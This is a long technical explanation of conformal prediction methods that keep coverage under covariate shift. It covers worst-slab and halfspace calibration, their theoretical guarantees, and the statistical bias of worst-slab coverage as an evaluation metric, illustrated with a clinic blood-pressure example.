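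To illustrate the second step, suppose twelve patients, in order of age, have errors of 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, 6, 2, 7, 12, 5, 15 and 9 mmHg, and the analyst wants 75% coverage in every slab with at least four patients. A threshold of 7 mmHg covers nine of the twelve, which is enough for the group as a whole, but it covers only one of the four oldest. A threshold of 9 mmHg still misses two of those four. A threshold of 12 mmHg misses only one patient, so every run of four or more neighbours has at least 75% coverage, and 12 mmHg is the threshold for this direction.

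For a given threshold, the search looks for the run of neighbours with the highest share of misses, among all runs of at least L = δn points. Computer scientists call this the maximum-density segment problem and studied it to find stretches of DNA rich in the bases G and C. Running totals give the share of misses in any one run immediately, but there are about n²/2 runs. Chung and Lu (2008), in *An Optimal Algorithm for the Maximum-Density Segment Problem*, recount an observation by Xiaoqiu Huang that reduces this number. A run of 2L or more points splits into two runs of at least L, and at least one of them has as high a share of misses as the whole. The search can therefore ignore runs of 2L or more points. In the population, the worst slab never needs to hold more than about twice the minimum mass.

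Goldwasser, Kao and Lu reduce the work to order n in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Computing Maximum-Density Sequence Segments with Bioinformatics Applications*. Their algorithm moves the starting point of the run from right to left. Suppose the best run from point j ends at point j′. If the best run from some earlier start ends to the right of j′, it cannot have a higher density than the run from j. The algorithm therefore never has to search to the right of an end it has already found. Both ends move only leftwards, and a precomputed table lets the algorithm skip stretches in between. Chung and Lu achieve the same speed when run length also has an upper limit. Cauchois and colleagues cite that version, although slabs have no upper limit and the simpler algorithm would suffice.

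When several patients share a value of v·x, for example because the clinic records age in whole years, a slab must include all of them or none. Both algorithms can handle this by treating the tied points as one wider item. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, say that slab searches do not adapt well to categorical data. For instance, if an analyst codes five hospitals as the numbers 1 to 5, the slabs along that feature depend on an arbitrary order.

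Cauchois and colleagues give the total number of operations as order knd, which is 250 million for 5,000 directions, 5,000 points and 10 features. Sorting the points along each direction and searching for the threshold add somewhat to this. The search needs only about 13 trials per direction, because raising the threshold never lowers coverage, so the analyst can halve the list of candidate scores each time.

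### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Algorithm 1 works with a sample of patients and a sample of directions, and Theorem 2 of Cauchois and colleagues allows for error from both. Let V be the VC dimension of the slabs and K a universal constant whose value the theorem leaves open. For any u > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−u), a share of at least

1 − α_v − K√((1 + u)/k)

of all directions have coverage of at least 1 − α⁺ in every slab of mass at least δ⁺, where

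α⁺ = α + K√((V log n + u)/(δn)) and δ⁺ = δ + K√((V log n + u)/n).

If the scores have a continuous distribution, then in at least a fraction α_v − 1/k − K√((1 + u)/k) of directions, the worst coverage is also at most 1 − α plus an error of the same order. This rules out a threshold that is far too large in every direction.

Both errors vanish as n grows, but they are large at ordinary sample sizes. Take d = 10, n = 5,000, δ = 1/3 and α = 0.05, and set K = 1 and u = 3, so that the statement holds with probability 95%. Slabs include halfspaces, so V is at least 11. The error added to α is then at least √((11 × 8.52 + 3)/1,667) = 0.24, almost five times α. The theorem therefore gives 71% coverage in slabs with 47% of the population, instead of 95% coverage in slabs with a third of the population. A set with 95% marginal coverage already does better, since its miscoverage in a slab with 47% of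 the population is at most 0.05/0.47, or 11%. With the other values unchanged, the error falls to 0.05 at about 160,000 calibration points and to 0.01 at about 5.2 million.

The actual error is probably far smaller. In one fixed slab with 1,667 patients and 95% coverage, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Searching over many slabs multiplies this several times, but hardly fifty times. The theorem is better read as a result about how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves it.

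An analyst who specifies the directions in advance needs less data. Along a single direction, slabs are intervals on a line, which have a VC dimension of 2, and the error in the example drops from 0.24 to 0.11. More generally, Braun and colleagues note that for a finite list of directions, the error depends on the VC dimension of the slabs along only those directions.

The other error term, K√((1 + u)/k), does not depend on d. With 5,000 directions and K = 1 it is 0.028, whether there are 10 features or 10,000. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country. But Algorithm 1 estimates only the share of directions that have good coverage, and in high dimension this share can be close to 1 while the one direction that matters has very poor coverage.

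### Most directions in high dimension

If the analyst has no particular shifts in mind, the natural choice is to draw v uniformly from all directions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the distribution of the angle θ between such a direction and any fixed one. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions all angles are equally likely. As d grows, the density concentrates near 90°, and the probability that θ differs from 90° by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this concentration using the inner product of two random unit vectors, which is of order 1/√d.

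Suppose coverage is poor only along one line. With 10 features, about 1.5% of random directions lie within 45° of that line, so a sample of 5,000 directions contains about 75 of them. With 100 features, the probability is roughly one in 10¹⁶, and no feasible sample will contain any.

Drawing more directions would not help, because the algorithm may leave a share α_v of them unprotected. At α_v = 0.05, that share could include every direction within 53° of the bad line when there are 10 features, and every direction within 79° when there are 100.

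The effect on coverage can be calculated for a version of the clinic with d features, including age, that are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The patients over 65 are still the oldest fifth, and δ = 0.2. At a threshold of 10 mmHg, the worst slab along the age axis has 50% coverage. Along a direction at a typical distance from that axis, the worst slab has 83% coverage with 10 features and 88% with 100, because only 34% and 24% of its patients, respectively, are over 65. Slabs in such a direction mix patients of all ages, so they hardly reveal the low coverage among patients over 65. With unlimited calibration data and directions, a 90% target and α_v = 0.05, Algorithm 1 would choose the following thresholds.

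| Features | Directions the algorithm may ignore | Threshold | Coverage of patients over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | within 53° of the age axis | 16.0 mmHg | 80% |
| 100 | within 79° | 12.9 mmHg | 65% |
| 2,048 | within 87.5° | 10.8 mmHg | 54% |

Protection in every direction would take 18 mmHg. With 2,048 features, the algorithm adds less than a millimetre to the non-robust threshold.

Real features are seldom independent and equally spread, which can help. If age has ten times the standard deviation of each of 99 other features, the correlation between v·x and age is typically about 0.7 instead of 0.1. Random directions then follow the main variation in the data fairly well. But changing a feature's units, say from years to months, also changes its spread and can change the result of Algorithm 1. An analyst who draws directions uniformly should therefore decide on the scale of each feature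 first.

A better remedy is to choose a distribution of directions that represents plausible future shifts, as Cauchois and colleagues intend. Their theorem holds for any choice. An analyst worried about time and age can split the probability equally between those two axes and set α_v below one half, so that neither can be left out. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, measures worst-slab coverage with slabs along one feature at a time, each containing at least a fifth of the search observations. With 10 features, it searches 10 directions. This search cannot miss a problem that follows a single feature, but it can miss one that builds up over many, since a direction with equal weight on all 10 features is 72° from every axis.

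### A test with a misspecified model

Cauchois and colleagues tried Algorithm 1 on synthetic data with 10 inputs, where they could control how wrong the model was. The inputs and the noise ε are independent and standard normal, and the outcome is y = x·θ₀ + ε for a unit vector θ₀. The model predicts x·θ_t instead, where θ_t = √(1 − t²) θ₀ + tθ₁ and θ₁ is a unit vector orthogonal to θ₀. The model is correct at t = 0 and uses an entirely wrong combination of the inputs at t = 1. The nonconformity score is the squared error.

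They calibrated on 5,000 points with a 95% target, δ = 1/3, α_v = 0.05 and 5,000 directions drawn uniformly. They tested on another 5,000 points, drawn after moving the mean of the first input from 0 to 2 (two standard deviations) without changing the relation between x and y. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

At t = 0, the error is just ε, which does not depend on x, so no change in the input distribution can affect coverage. Both the standard and the robust intervals reach 95% coverage, as they should. The robust intervals are slightly wider than the ideal length of 3.92 because some slabs contain more large errors than others by chance, and the algorithm widens the intervals as if these differences were real.

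As t grows, both kinds of interval widen. In the population, the length of the standard interval is 3.92 × √(3 − 2√(1 − t²)), which reaches 6.79 at t = 1. Intervals of this length would keep coverage at 95% if the test inputs came from the original distribution. Under the shift, Cauchois and colleagues found that the standard intervals lost substantial coverage as t increased, while the robust intervals kept proper coverage over a reasonably wide range of t.

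The guarantee over slabs does not explain this encouraging result. The density ratio of the test inputs is exp(2x₁ − 2), where x₁ is the first input. The ratio rises with x₁, so the shift is a mixture of halfspaces, but about 83% of the mixture's weight lies on halfspaces that each contain less than a third of the population. Even with 95% coverage in every slab of mass 1/3 along x₁, the bound on small level sets guarantees only about 55% coverage under this shift.

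How much coverage the standard intervals lose depends on the angle between the shift and θ₀ − θ_t, the direction in which the model's predictions are off. At t = 1, coverage stays at 95% if the two are orthogonal and falls to 63% if they coincide. In the second case, even protecting the worst direction exactly would help little. The smallest threshold that gives 95% coverage in every slab of mass 1/3 lengthens the interval by about 8% and raises coverage only to 69%.

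The threshold rises so little because a slab of limited mass can include only one of the two regions where misses concentrate. These regions are at opposite ends of the direction θ₀ − θ_t, where the model predicts too low at one end and too high at the other. At t = 1, the standard intervals have about 93% coverage in the worst slab of mass 1/3, but 86% in the region of the same mass that combines the two ends.

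Cauchois and colleagues also observe that, for a given interval length, the standard method has lower coverage than theirs. But for a given model both methods return x·θ_t plus or minus a constant, so intervals of equal length are identical and have the same coverage. A standard interval can match the length of a robust one only if its model is more misspecified, and its lower coverage then comes from the worse model. The robust interval is in effect a standard interval with a higher coverage target, and Algorithm 1's contribution is to choose that target from the data. Judging how well it chooses would require a comparison with ordinary 97% or 98% intervals, which the experiment does not include.

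## Halfspaces

A halfspace v·x ≥ a is a slab with no upper limit, such as patients over 65. Reversing the sign of v gives halfspaces with no lower limit, such as patients under 30. The halfspace family consists of all restrictions to halfspaces with mass at least δ.

Halfspaces suit a population that drifts in one direction, toward inputs where the model's errors are larger. For example, a clinic's patients may get older over time, and the model may predict less accurately for older patients. By the level-set argument for slabs, protection over halfspaces extends to shifts whose density ratio rises with v·x, except for what is lost on level sets smaller than δ. Halfspaces are less suited to drift over calendar time, because every future date lies beyond the calibration data and no reweighting of past patients can produce next year's patients. The most recent third of the data is a halfspace,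 but protecting it helps only if next year resembles recent months.

### Regressing the scores on the inputs

Algorithm 1 samples thousands of directions, and in high dimension almost all of them are far from the one that matters. Cauchois and colleagues propose a second method, Algorithm 2, which estimates a single direction from the data:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts, with n₁ and n₂ points.
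2. On the first part, fit a linear regression of the nonconformity scores on the inputs. Its coefficients form the direction v̂.
3. On the second part, find the smallest threshold at which every halfspace v̂·x ≥ a with at least δn₂ points has coverage of at least 1 − α.

The split matters because v̂ partly fits noise in the sample used to estimate it. If the analyst reused that sample in the third step, the noise would make coverage look lower than it is.

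The third step is easy with halfspaces. In the earlier example of twelve patients in order of age, 45 slabs contain at least four patients, but only nine halfspaces at the older end do, ranging from the oldest four patients to all twelve. The threshold for 75% coverage is again 12 mmHg, since 9 mmHg misses two of the four oldest.

The regression takes on the order of nd·min(n, d) operations for n points and d features. For 5,000 points and 10 features, that is 500,000 operations, compared with 250 million for Algorithm 1 with 5,000 directions. With 2,048 features, Algorithm 1 takes only about 2.4 times as many operations as the regression.

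In a variant, a classifier replaces the regression. The analyst labels the scores in the upper half as large and the rest as small, and trains a support vector machine, which looks for a hyperplane with the two classes on opposite sides. The direction perpendicular to that hyperplane becomes v̂. (Cauchois and colleagues combined both versions with halfspaces in their image-recognition tests.)

How close v̂ comes to the right direction depends on the number of features. Take the earlier version of the clinic with d independent, normally distributed features. The error rises by 1.4 mmHg on average for each standard deviation of age, and scatters around this line with a standard deviation of 3.9 mmHg. If the regression includes an intercept, the tangent of the angle between v̂ and the age axis is typically about

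(3.9/1.4) · √((d − 1)/(n₁ − d − 1)).

The table gives the results for 2,500 patients in the regression, a 90% target and δ = 0.2, assuming unlimited data for the third step. For comparison, the last column gives the thresholds found earlier for Algorithm 1.

| Features | Typical angle from the age axis | Threshold, Algorithm 2 | Coverage of patients over 65 | Threshold, Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
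| 10 | 10° | 17.8 mmHg | 89% | 16.0 mmHg |
| 100 | 30° | 17.2 mmHg | 86% | 12.9 mmHg |
| 2,048 | 80° | 12.7 mmHg | 63% | 10.8 mmHg |

Full protection requires 18 mmHg, so at 100 features the regression is already far better than random directions. Unlike sampling random directions, the regression also improves with more data. With 50,000 patients, the angle for 2,048 features falls to about 30°.

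### One worst direction for every threshold

This example has only one troublesome direction, but in general the worst direction can change with the threshold. Suppose the heaviest fifth of the clinic's patients, none of them over 65, have errors of 30 mmHg in 15% of cases and errors between 0 and 10 mmHg otherwise. At a threshold of 10 mmHg, the worst halfspace of mass 0.2 contains the patients over 65, half of whose outcomes fall outside their intervals. At 20 mmHg, none of the older patients' outcomes fall outside their intervals, and the worst halfspace contains the heaviest patients, for whom 15% do.

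The regression depends on the average score, which is 10 mmHg for the older patients, 8.75 for the heaviest and 5 for the rest. The direction v̂ therefore lies between age and weight, and halfspaces along it mix the two groups. If the heaviest patients never make up more than two thirds of such a halfspace, a threshold of 20 mmHg passes the test in step 3 and leaves them with 85% coverage. The classifier's direction would be closer to age, because it treats an error of 30 mmHg the same as one of 6 mmHg.

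Assumption A2 of Cauchois and colleagues rules such cases out. It uses stochastic dominance: one distribution of scores dominates another if, for every q, it gives at least as high a probability of a score of q or more. The assumption is that some direction v* has two properties:

- As τ rises, the distribution of the scores in the halfspace v*·x ≥ τ rises in the dominance order.
- The scores in the halfspace v*·x ≥ τ dominate those in any halfspace u·x ≥ t that has at least the same mass.

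Miscoverage at threshold q is the probability of a score above q. So for every halfspace of mass at least δ, there is one along v* with the same mass and equal or lower coverage at every threshold. This requires v*·X to have a continuous distribution, so that a halfspace of exactly the right mass exists. An analyst who knew v* could therefore find the lowest coverage by checking only halfspaces along v*.

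### Noise that grows in one direction

The main example that satisfies A2 is a regression with uneven noise,

Y = μ(X) + h(v·X) · ε,

where h is a nonnegative function that never decreases and ε is standard normal and independent of X. The model predicts μ(x) correctly, and the score is the absolute or squared error. Since the noise at x has standard deviation h(v·x), the shortest interval with coverage 1 − α at x is μ(x) ± z · h(v·x), with z = 1.96 for 95%. Cauchois and colleagues print z · √h for the half-width, which would be right if h were the variance. Where h = 4, their formula gives 3.92 instead of 7.84, and coverage of 67%.

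The first version of their paper proves that v satisfies A2 when the inputs are standard normal. A later version assumes only that every weighted sum of the inputs has a continuous distribution. A2 holds because miscoverage at x depends only on v·x and never falls as v·x rises. Among regions of a given mass, the halfspace along v with the highest values of v·x therefore has the most misses.

The argument holds for competing regions of any shape, not only halfspaces. In this model, protecting halfspaces along the single direction v is as demanding as protecting all regions of mass δ, so a threshold that protects these halfspaces also maintains coverage under any covariate shift with a density ratio of at most 1/δ. The αδ approach gives the same protection without assuming the model, but usually with wider sets.

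Proposition 3 gives conditions under which least squares finds v*. It assumes A2 and that the inputs are rotationally symmetric after a linear rescaling, which is true of normal inputs with mean zero, whatever their correlations. It also assumes that the scores are nonnegative with a finite second moment, and that E[s(X, Y)X] is not zero.

To see why it works, compare v* with another direction u, scaled so that u·X and v*·X have the same variance. By the symmetry, they also have the same distribution, so a cut-off t gives halfspaces of equal mass along both. A2 then implies, for every q and t,

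P(s(X, Y) ≥ q and v*·X ≥ t) ≥ P(s(X, Y) ≥ q and u·X ≥ t).

High scores thus coincide with high values of v*·X at least as often as with high values of u·X. Integrating over q and t gives E[s(X, Y)(v*·X)] ≥ E[s(X, Y)(u·X)]. The least-squares coefficients point in the direction u that maximises E[s(X, Y)(u·X)] among directions with equal Var(u·X), so they are proportional to v*.

A similar result holds for single index models, in which the average outcome depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) shows that, for normal inputs, linear regression recovers the weights up to a constant factor, however curved the relation is, provided that the weighted sum and the average outcome are correlated. *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (2018) explains the corresponding result for elliptically symmetric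 inputs, a wider class, where the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Algorithm 2 uses the score in place of the outcome.

The second of these papers subtracts the average from each input before fitting the regression. Algorithm 2 as first printed neither does this nor includes an intercept. This does not affect Proposition 3, whose symmetry condition implies that the inputs have mean zero, but it matters for inputs such as age and weight, whose means are not zero. Suppose the error averages 10 mmHg and rises by 1 mmHg per standard deviation of age, while weight has no effect. Age has a mean of 54 years and a standard deviation of 18, and weight, independent of age, has a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 15. With both features in units of their standard deviations, a regression without an intercept gives coefficients of 1.6 for age and 1.0 for weight. This direction is 32° from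 the age axis, and more data would not correct it. With an intercept, the coefficients are 1 and 0.

Many real inputs are skewed or categorical, so the symmetry is approximate at best. Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that least squares may not find the worst direction in more general models, but they call it a reasonable heuristic there.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Theorem 3 concerns coverage in all halfspaces of mass at least δ, although Algorithm 2 checks only those along v̂. It assumes A2, continuous distributions, and convergence of v̂ to v* and of the score function to a limit. The worst-case coverage over all halfspaces is then

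1 − α + u_n + ε_n,

where u_n ≥ 0 and ε_n tends to zero as both parts of the calibration data grow. If tied scores also become rare, u_n tends to zero too, so the threshold is eventually no larger than the worst halfspace requires.

The proof passes from the sample to the population and then from one direction to all:

- In the second part of the data, step 3 makes the worst coverage along v̂ at least 1 − α. Without ties it is at most 1/(δn₂) higher, or 0.2 percentage points for δ = 0.2 and 2,500 points.
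- Halfspaces along a fixed direction are nested and have a VC dimension of only 1, so coverage in the sample approaches coverage in the population for all of them at once.
- Worst-case coverage changes continuously with the direction, so v* can replace v̂ in the limit.
- By A2, no halfspace in any other direction has lower coverage than the worst one along v*.

The theorem gives no rate, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many patients are enough. If A2 fails, the last step fails too, but the finite-sample guarantee along v̂ still holds. With the constants used earlier for slabs (K = 1, u = 3, δ = 1/3) and 2,500 points in the second part, the error added to α is 0.11. This is about the same as for slabs along one direction fixed in advance with 5,000 points, and less than half the error for slabs in all directions of a 10-dimensional space.

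A2 is a strong assumption about an unknown distribution, which conflicts with the method's aim of working for any distribution. An analyst can partly test A2 by computing coverage along other plausible directions at the chosen threshold. If a halfspace in one of those directions has clearly lower coverage than every halfspace along v̂, either A2 is false or the regression has missed v*.

### Errors that grow at both ends

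Proposition 3 excludes the case E[s(X, Y)X] = 0, which can arise in ordinary data. In the clinic example, the large errors occur among the youngest and oldest tenths of patients. With δ = 0.1, the halfspace at either end would be enough to show that the threshold should be 18 mmHg. But if the age distribution is symmetric, the large errors at the two ends cancel and the regression slope for age is zero.

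The direction v̂ is then sampling noise. With 10 features, a random direction is typically about 72° from the age axis. Calibrating along it raises the threshold only to about 12 mmHg, which covers 60% of the patients in either group. Calibrating along a direction at right angles to the axis would leave the threshold at 10 mmHg. More data does not help, because the quantity the regression estimates is zero. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* notes the same failure for centred normal inputs and any relation symmetric about zero.

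Cauchois and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on a misspecified model that has the same problem, since its misses concentrate equally at both ends of one direction. Algorithm 2 would have had no signal to find, however misspecified the model was.

If one end is somewhat worse than the other, the slope is small but not zero, so the regression can still find the direction with more data. Protecting the worse end is enough, because the same threshold applies to everyone and the other end needs a smaller one.

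*Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (2014) addresses the same weakness of least squares in data visualisation and proposes transforming the outcome and the inputs. For the clinic, adding each patient's distance from the average age as a feature would be enough. Both groups would then lie at the same end of the new axis and form one halfspace with 20% of the patients.

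The later version of Cauchois and colleagues' paper offers a more general remedy. It replaces v·x with a flexible function v(x), and halfspaces with the level sets v(x) ≥ a. The method estimates η(x), the probability that a patient with inputs x scores at least as high as a patient drawn at random. In this clinic η is 0.70 for the youngest and oldest tenths and 0.45 for everyone else, so one level set of η contains exactly those two groups. The method compares the scores of all pairs of patients and fits a kernel regression, which can follow curved relations, to the results. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to η, and that if A2 holds for a broad enough class of functions, the worst function in the class is a nondecreasing function of η.

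The level sets of a fixed function are nested, like halfspaces along a fixed direction, so calibration needs no more data than it does with halfspaces. Estimating η does require more data, especially with many features, and Cauchois and colleagues used only linear directions in their high-dimensional experiments.

### Halfspaces compared with slabs

Since slabs include halfspaces, the threshold for slabs is never smaller than the threshold for halfspaces at the same δ and for the same directions. The two are equal if miscoverage rises or falls steadily along each direction, because the worst slab is then at one end. Theory requires sample sizes of the same order for both families. This holds even if the analyst limits the directions, because the VC dimension of the slabs is still at most a constant times that of the halfspaces, as Cauchois and colleagues prove in *Knowing what you know*.

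Protection over halfspaces gives some protection over slabs. A slab of mass δ is the overlap of two opposite-facing halfspaces whose masses add up to 1 + δ. The smaller halfspace has mass at most (1 + δ)/2 and miscoverage at most α, so its misses make up at most α(1 + δ)/2 of the population. Even if all of these misses fall inside the slab, the slab's miscoverage is at most α(1 + δ)/(2δ). For α = 0.1 and δ = 1/3, this bound is 20%.

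An example with three bands shows when the two families differ. Let x be uniform over a low, a middle and a high band of equal mass, and let y be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the band. The model correctly predicts zero everywhere, so the score is |y| and the threshold is the half-width of the interval. The table gives the thresholds for α = 0.1 and δ = 1/3 with unlimited calibration data.

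| Noise in the low, middle and high bands | Split conformal | Halfspaces | Slabs | αδ route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 2.128 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2.278 | 3.290 | 3.290 | 3.308 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2.278 | 2.615 | 3.290 | 3.308 |

When the noise is equal at every x, coverage is 90% at every x, so the interval needs no widening to be robust over halfspaces or slabs. The αδ method still widens it by 29%, because it allows for misses that cluster in some unknown third of the population.

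When only the high band is noisy, the ordinary threshold of 2.278 covers about 98% of outcomes in each quiet band and 75% in the noisy one. The high band is a halfspace of mass 1/3, so both families require 90% coverage there, which needs a threshold of 2 × 1.645 = 3.290. The αδ route gives almost the same threshold because nearly all the misses at that threshold fall in that third of the population.

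Moving the noise to the middle band changes neither the ordinary threshold nor that of the αδ route, since both depend only on the overall distribution of the scores. The slab threshold is unchanged too, because the middle band is a slab. But a halfspace that contains the whole middle band must also contain a quiet band, which dilutes the misses. The worst halfspace holds two thirds of the population, and its threshold t satisfies

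½ · P(|Z| > t) + ½ · P(|Z| > t/2) = 0.1, where Z is standard normal.

The solution is t = 2.615. Coverage is then 99.1% in the quiet bands and 80.9% in the middle band, close to the 80% that the general bound allows.

If no shift occurs, a threshold of 3.290 is conservative, covering 96.6% of outcomes overall, with 90% in the noisy band and 99.9% in the others. With the noise in the middle band and no shift, the halfspace threshold covers 93.0%. Its narrower intervals suffice if the population drifts one way. A density ratio that rises with x gives the high band at least as large a share as the middle band, so the middle band's share is at most half and coverage stays at 90% or more. If the population instead gathers in the middle band, the halfspace threshold's coverage falls to 80.9%, and only the slab threshold or the αδ route maintains 90%.

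## Searching for the worst slab in finite data

The thresholds for the three noise bands assume that the analyst knows the coverage of every slab exactly. With a finite sample, she has to estimate it, and a search over thousands of slabs will find some with low observed coverage even if the true coverage is 90% everywhere. This problem arises whether she uses worst-slab coverage (WSC) to test a prediction set or to choose its threshold.

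### Worst-slab coverage as a metric

Outside simulations, nobody can observe coverage at a single input, so Cauchois and colleagues proposed WSC as a substitute in *Knowing what you know*. They take a finished prediction set and a test sample, and draw 1,000 directions uniformly. Along each direction, they find the slab with the lowest observed coverage among those containing at least a fraction δ of the test points. Their experiments use δ = 0.2. They plot the distribution of the 1,000 results. To compare two methods, they use the same directions for both and look at the differences.

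On 10,000 ImageNet test images with a 90% coverage target, two methods designed to even out coverage raised worst-slab coverage (WSC) by 3–5 and 5–7 percentage points over ordinary split conformal prediction. In a simulation where the true coverage at each input was known, WSC ranked the methods in the right order.

A high WSC can also come from sets that are too wide. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) criticises the metric for not penalising overcoverage. A set that always contains every outcome scores 100%. In *TabReliBench*, BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small regression trees, comes close to the 90% target in its worst slab, but only because its intervals are much wider than those of the better models and cover too much overall.

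### Why the minimum is too low

Suppose coverage is exactly 90% at every input, the test sample has 1,500 points and δ = 0.1. The smallest slabs hold 150 points, and the observed coverage in one of them has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/150), or about 2.5 percentage points. If the sample is split into ten separate slabs of this size, the lowest observed coverage is on average about 86%, roughly 1.5 standard errors below the true 90%.

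The actual search covers far more slabs. A single direction has 913,276 runs of at least 150 neighbouring points, and the search may use 1,000 directions. In one slab of 150 points chosen in advance, an observed coverage of 79% or less would occur about once in 30,000 samples. Most of the slabs overlap heavily, so the search has far fewer independent chances of finding coverage this low than it has slabs, but still enough that such a result would be unremarkable.

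Braun and colleagues prove that the error always goes in this direction. The lowest observed coverage is never higher than the observed coverage in any particular slab, which averages 90% over repeated samples. The lowest therefore averages at most 90%, and strictly less because different slabs are lowest in different samples. They compare this to overfitting. To isolate the effect, they generated artificial data in which each outcome was covered at random, independently of the inputs. The average WSC fell as they added inputs, although by construction no slab was worse than any other.

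Cauchois and colleagues had partly allowed for this by bounding how far sets with exact conditional coverage can score below the target. The bound has the same form as the error bound for Algorithm 1, except that it stops growing with d once d exceeds the logarithm of the number of directions. Its constant is also unspecified, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether a WSC of 79% is a bad sign.

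### A failing set and a perfect one

Braun and colleagues then tested whether WSC can distinguish sets that fail from sets that do not. They drew eight inputs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², so only the first input matters, and the noise grows as x₁ moves away from zero. One method, split conformal prediction with the score |y| and 3,000 calibration points, gives every input the same interval. The other uses the true quantiles of Y at each x, so its coverage is exactly 90% everywhere.

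On 1,500 test points, the first method had a WSC of 0.740 and the second had 0.790. An analyst who saw only the second number would conclude that the second method, which is perfect, leaves some group with 79% coverage. If the smallest slabs held 150 points, 0.790 is about 4.5 standard errors below the true coverage.

The estimate for the failing method is closer to its true value, partly by luck. At δ = 0.1, the method's true worst slab contains the inputs with x₁ above 0.8 (or, equally, below −0.8) and has about 72% coverage. Random directions will not find exactly this slab. Of 1,000 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest to the first axis is typically about 25° away, and the worst slab along it has about 78% coverage. With unlimited data, a search over 1,000 directions would therefore give about 78% for the failing sets and 90% for the perfect ones. With 1,500 points, this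 gap of 12 percentage points shrinks to 5, because noise lowers the estimate for the perfect sets much more than the estimate for the failing ones.

More test data helps slowly. With 50,000 test points, the smallest slabs hold 5,000, and 4.5 standard errors are still about two percentage points. Braun and colleagues report that WSC still performs poorly at this sample size.

### Finding the slab on one part and scoring it on another

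The usual remedy comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. They set δ = 0.1, draw 1,000 directions and use 25% of the test data to find the worst slab. They then measure coverage in that slab on the other 75%. Because that 75% was not used to choose the slab, a method with exact conditional coverage scores 90% on average, however poor the search was. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) uses the same split. Romano and colleagues warn that a score of 90% does not prove that conditional coverage holds.

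The converse fails easily in small samples. One of their datasets, on protein levels in mice, leaves 580 test points. The search uses 145 of them, so a slab may hold as few as 15 points, and the standard error of its estimated coverage is then almost eight percentage points. The search will often pick a slab where coverage was low only by chance, and the held-out points will then show ordinary coverage there.

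Splitting can hide a real failure, because the held-out score estimates the true coverage of whichever slab the search picked, which can't be lower than the worst slab's. On average, the split version overestimates the worst slab's coverage and the in-sample version underestimates it. The in-sample version reports more failures, but it also reports them for perfect sets, as the 0.790 shows, so its scores are of little use without something to compare them with.

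Several recent papers use in-sample scores without such a comparison. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) searches windows that hold 20% of the test points, with a minimum of 30 points. This limits the number of slabs, but a coverage estimate from 30 points still has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) replaces v·x with nonlinear functions of x and finds minimum coverage up to 9.89% lower, which it counts as an improvement. Some of that drop may be chance, since more varied ways of ordering the same test points give the search more chances to find an unlucky group. The downward shift in the whole distribution of results over the paper's 1,000 draws is stronger evidence, because the number of draws does not bias the distribution as it does the minimum.

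An analyst can easily estimate how low the worst slab's coverage would be from noise alone. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) does this for bins. It calculates how far the worst bin would fall below the target if coverage were exactly on target in every bin, and compares the observed shortfall with that figure. For slabs, the analyst can keep the test inputs, replace each covered-or-missed result with a random one that has a 90% chance of being "covered", and repeat the search. In the eight-input experiment, such a search would return about 0.79, based on the perfect sets, and the failing sets are five points below that. This approach uses all the test data for the search and still accounts for the noise. If the question is whether coverage is uneven, the chance of "covered" should equal the method's own overall coverage. Otherwise, as the materials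 paper notes, a method that misses the target overall is penalised in every conditional test, however evenly its coverage is spread.

Searching fewer slabs also reduces the noise. *TabReliBench* sorts each numerical feature into at most five bins, picks the worst bin on one half of the test data and scores it on the other half. With 10 features there are at most 50 candidates instead of hundreds of millions. At the benchmark's maximum of 5,000 test points, the chosen bin holds about 500 held-out points, and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Over 81 regression datasets, the median WSC was below the median marginal coverage for every model, though only slightly for the best ones. Search bias cannot explain this gap, because the scores come from held-out points. The scores vary a good deal between random splits of the same dataset, as expected when a dataset with 200 observations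 leaves only about 10 held-out points in the chosen bin.

### Predicting coverage with a classifier

Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict coverage instead of searching for a single worst region. For each test point, let Z = 1 if the set covers the outcome and 0 if it misses. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, the input contains no information about Z, so no classifier can predict Z better than the constant 1 − α. If a classifier does better on unseen data, that is evidence of uneven or incorrect coverage. Its advantage over the constant is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

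The version they recommend, L₁-ERT, needs only a guess about whether coverage at x is above or below the target. Let h(x) be the classifier's estimate of coverage at x. The metric is the average over test points of

sgn(h(x) − (1 − α)) · (Z − (1 − α)),

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. If p(x) is the true coverage at x, a correct guess contributes |p(x) − (1 − α)| on average and a wrong guess contributes the same amount with a minus sign. So the metric can't exceed the true average deviation from the target, except through sampling error in the test data. Five-fold cross-validation ensures that the classifier never scores a point it has trained on.

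In the clinic with a threshold of 10 mmHg, coverage is 100% for the younger patients and 50% for the older ones. A classifier that separates the two groups gives an L₁-ERT of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. Half of this comes from overcoverage and half from undercoverage. Braun and colleagues show how to estimate the two parts separately.

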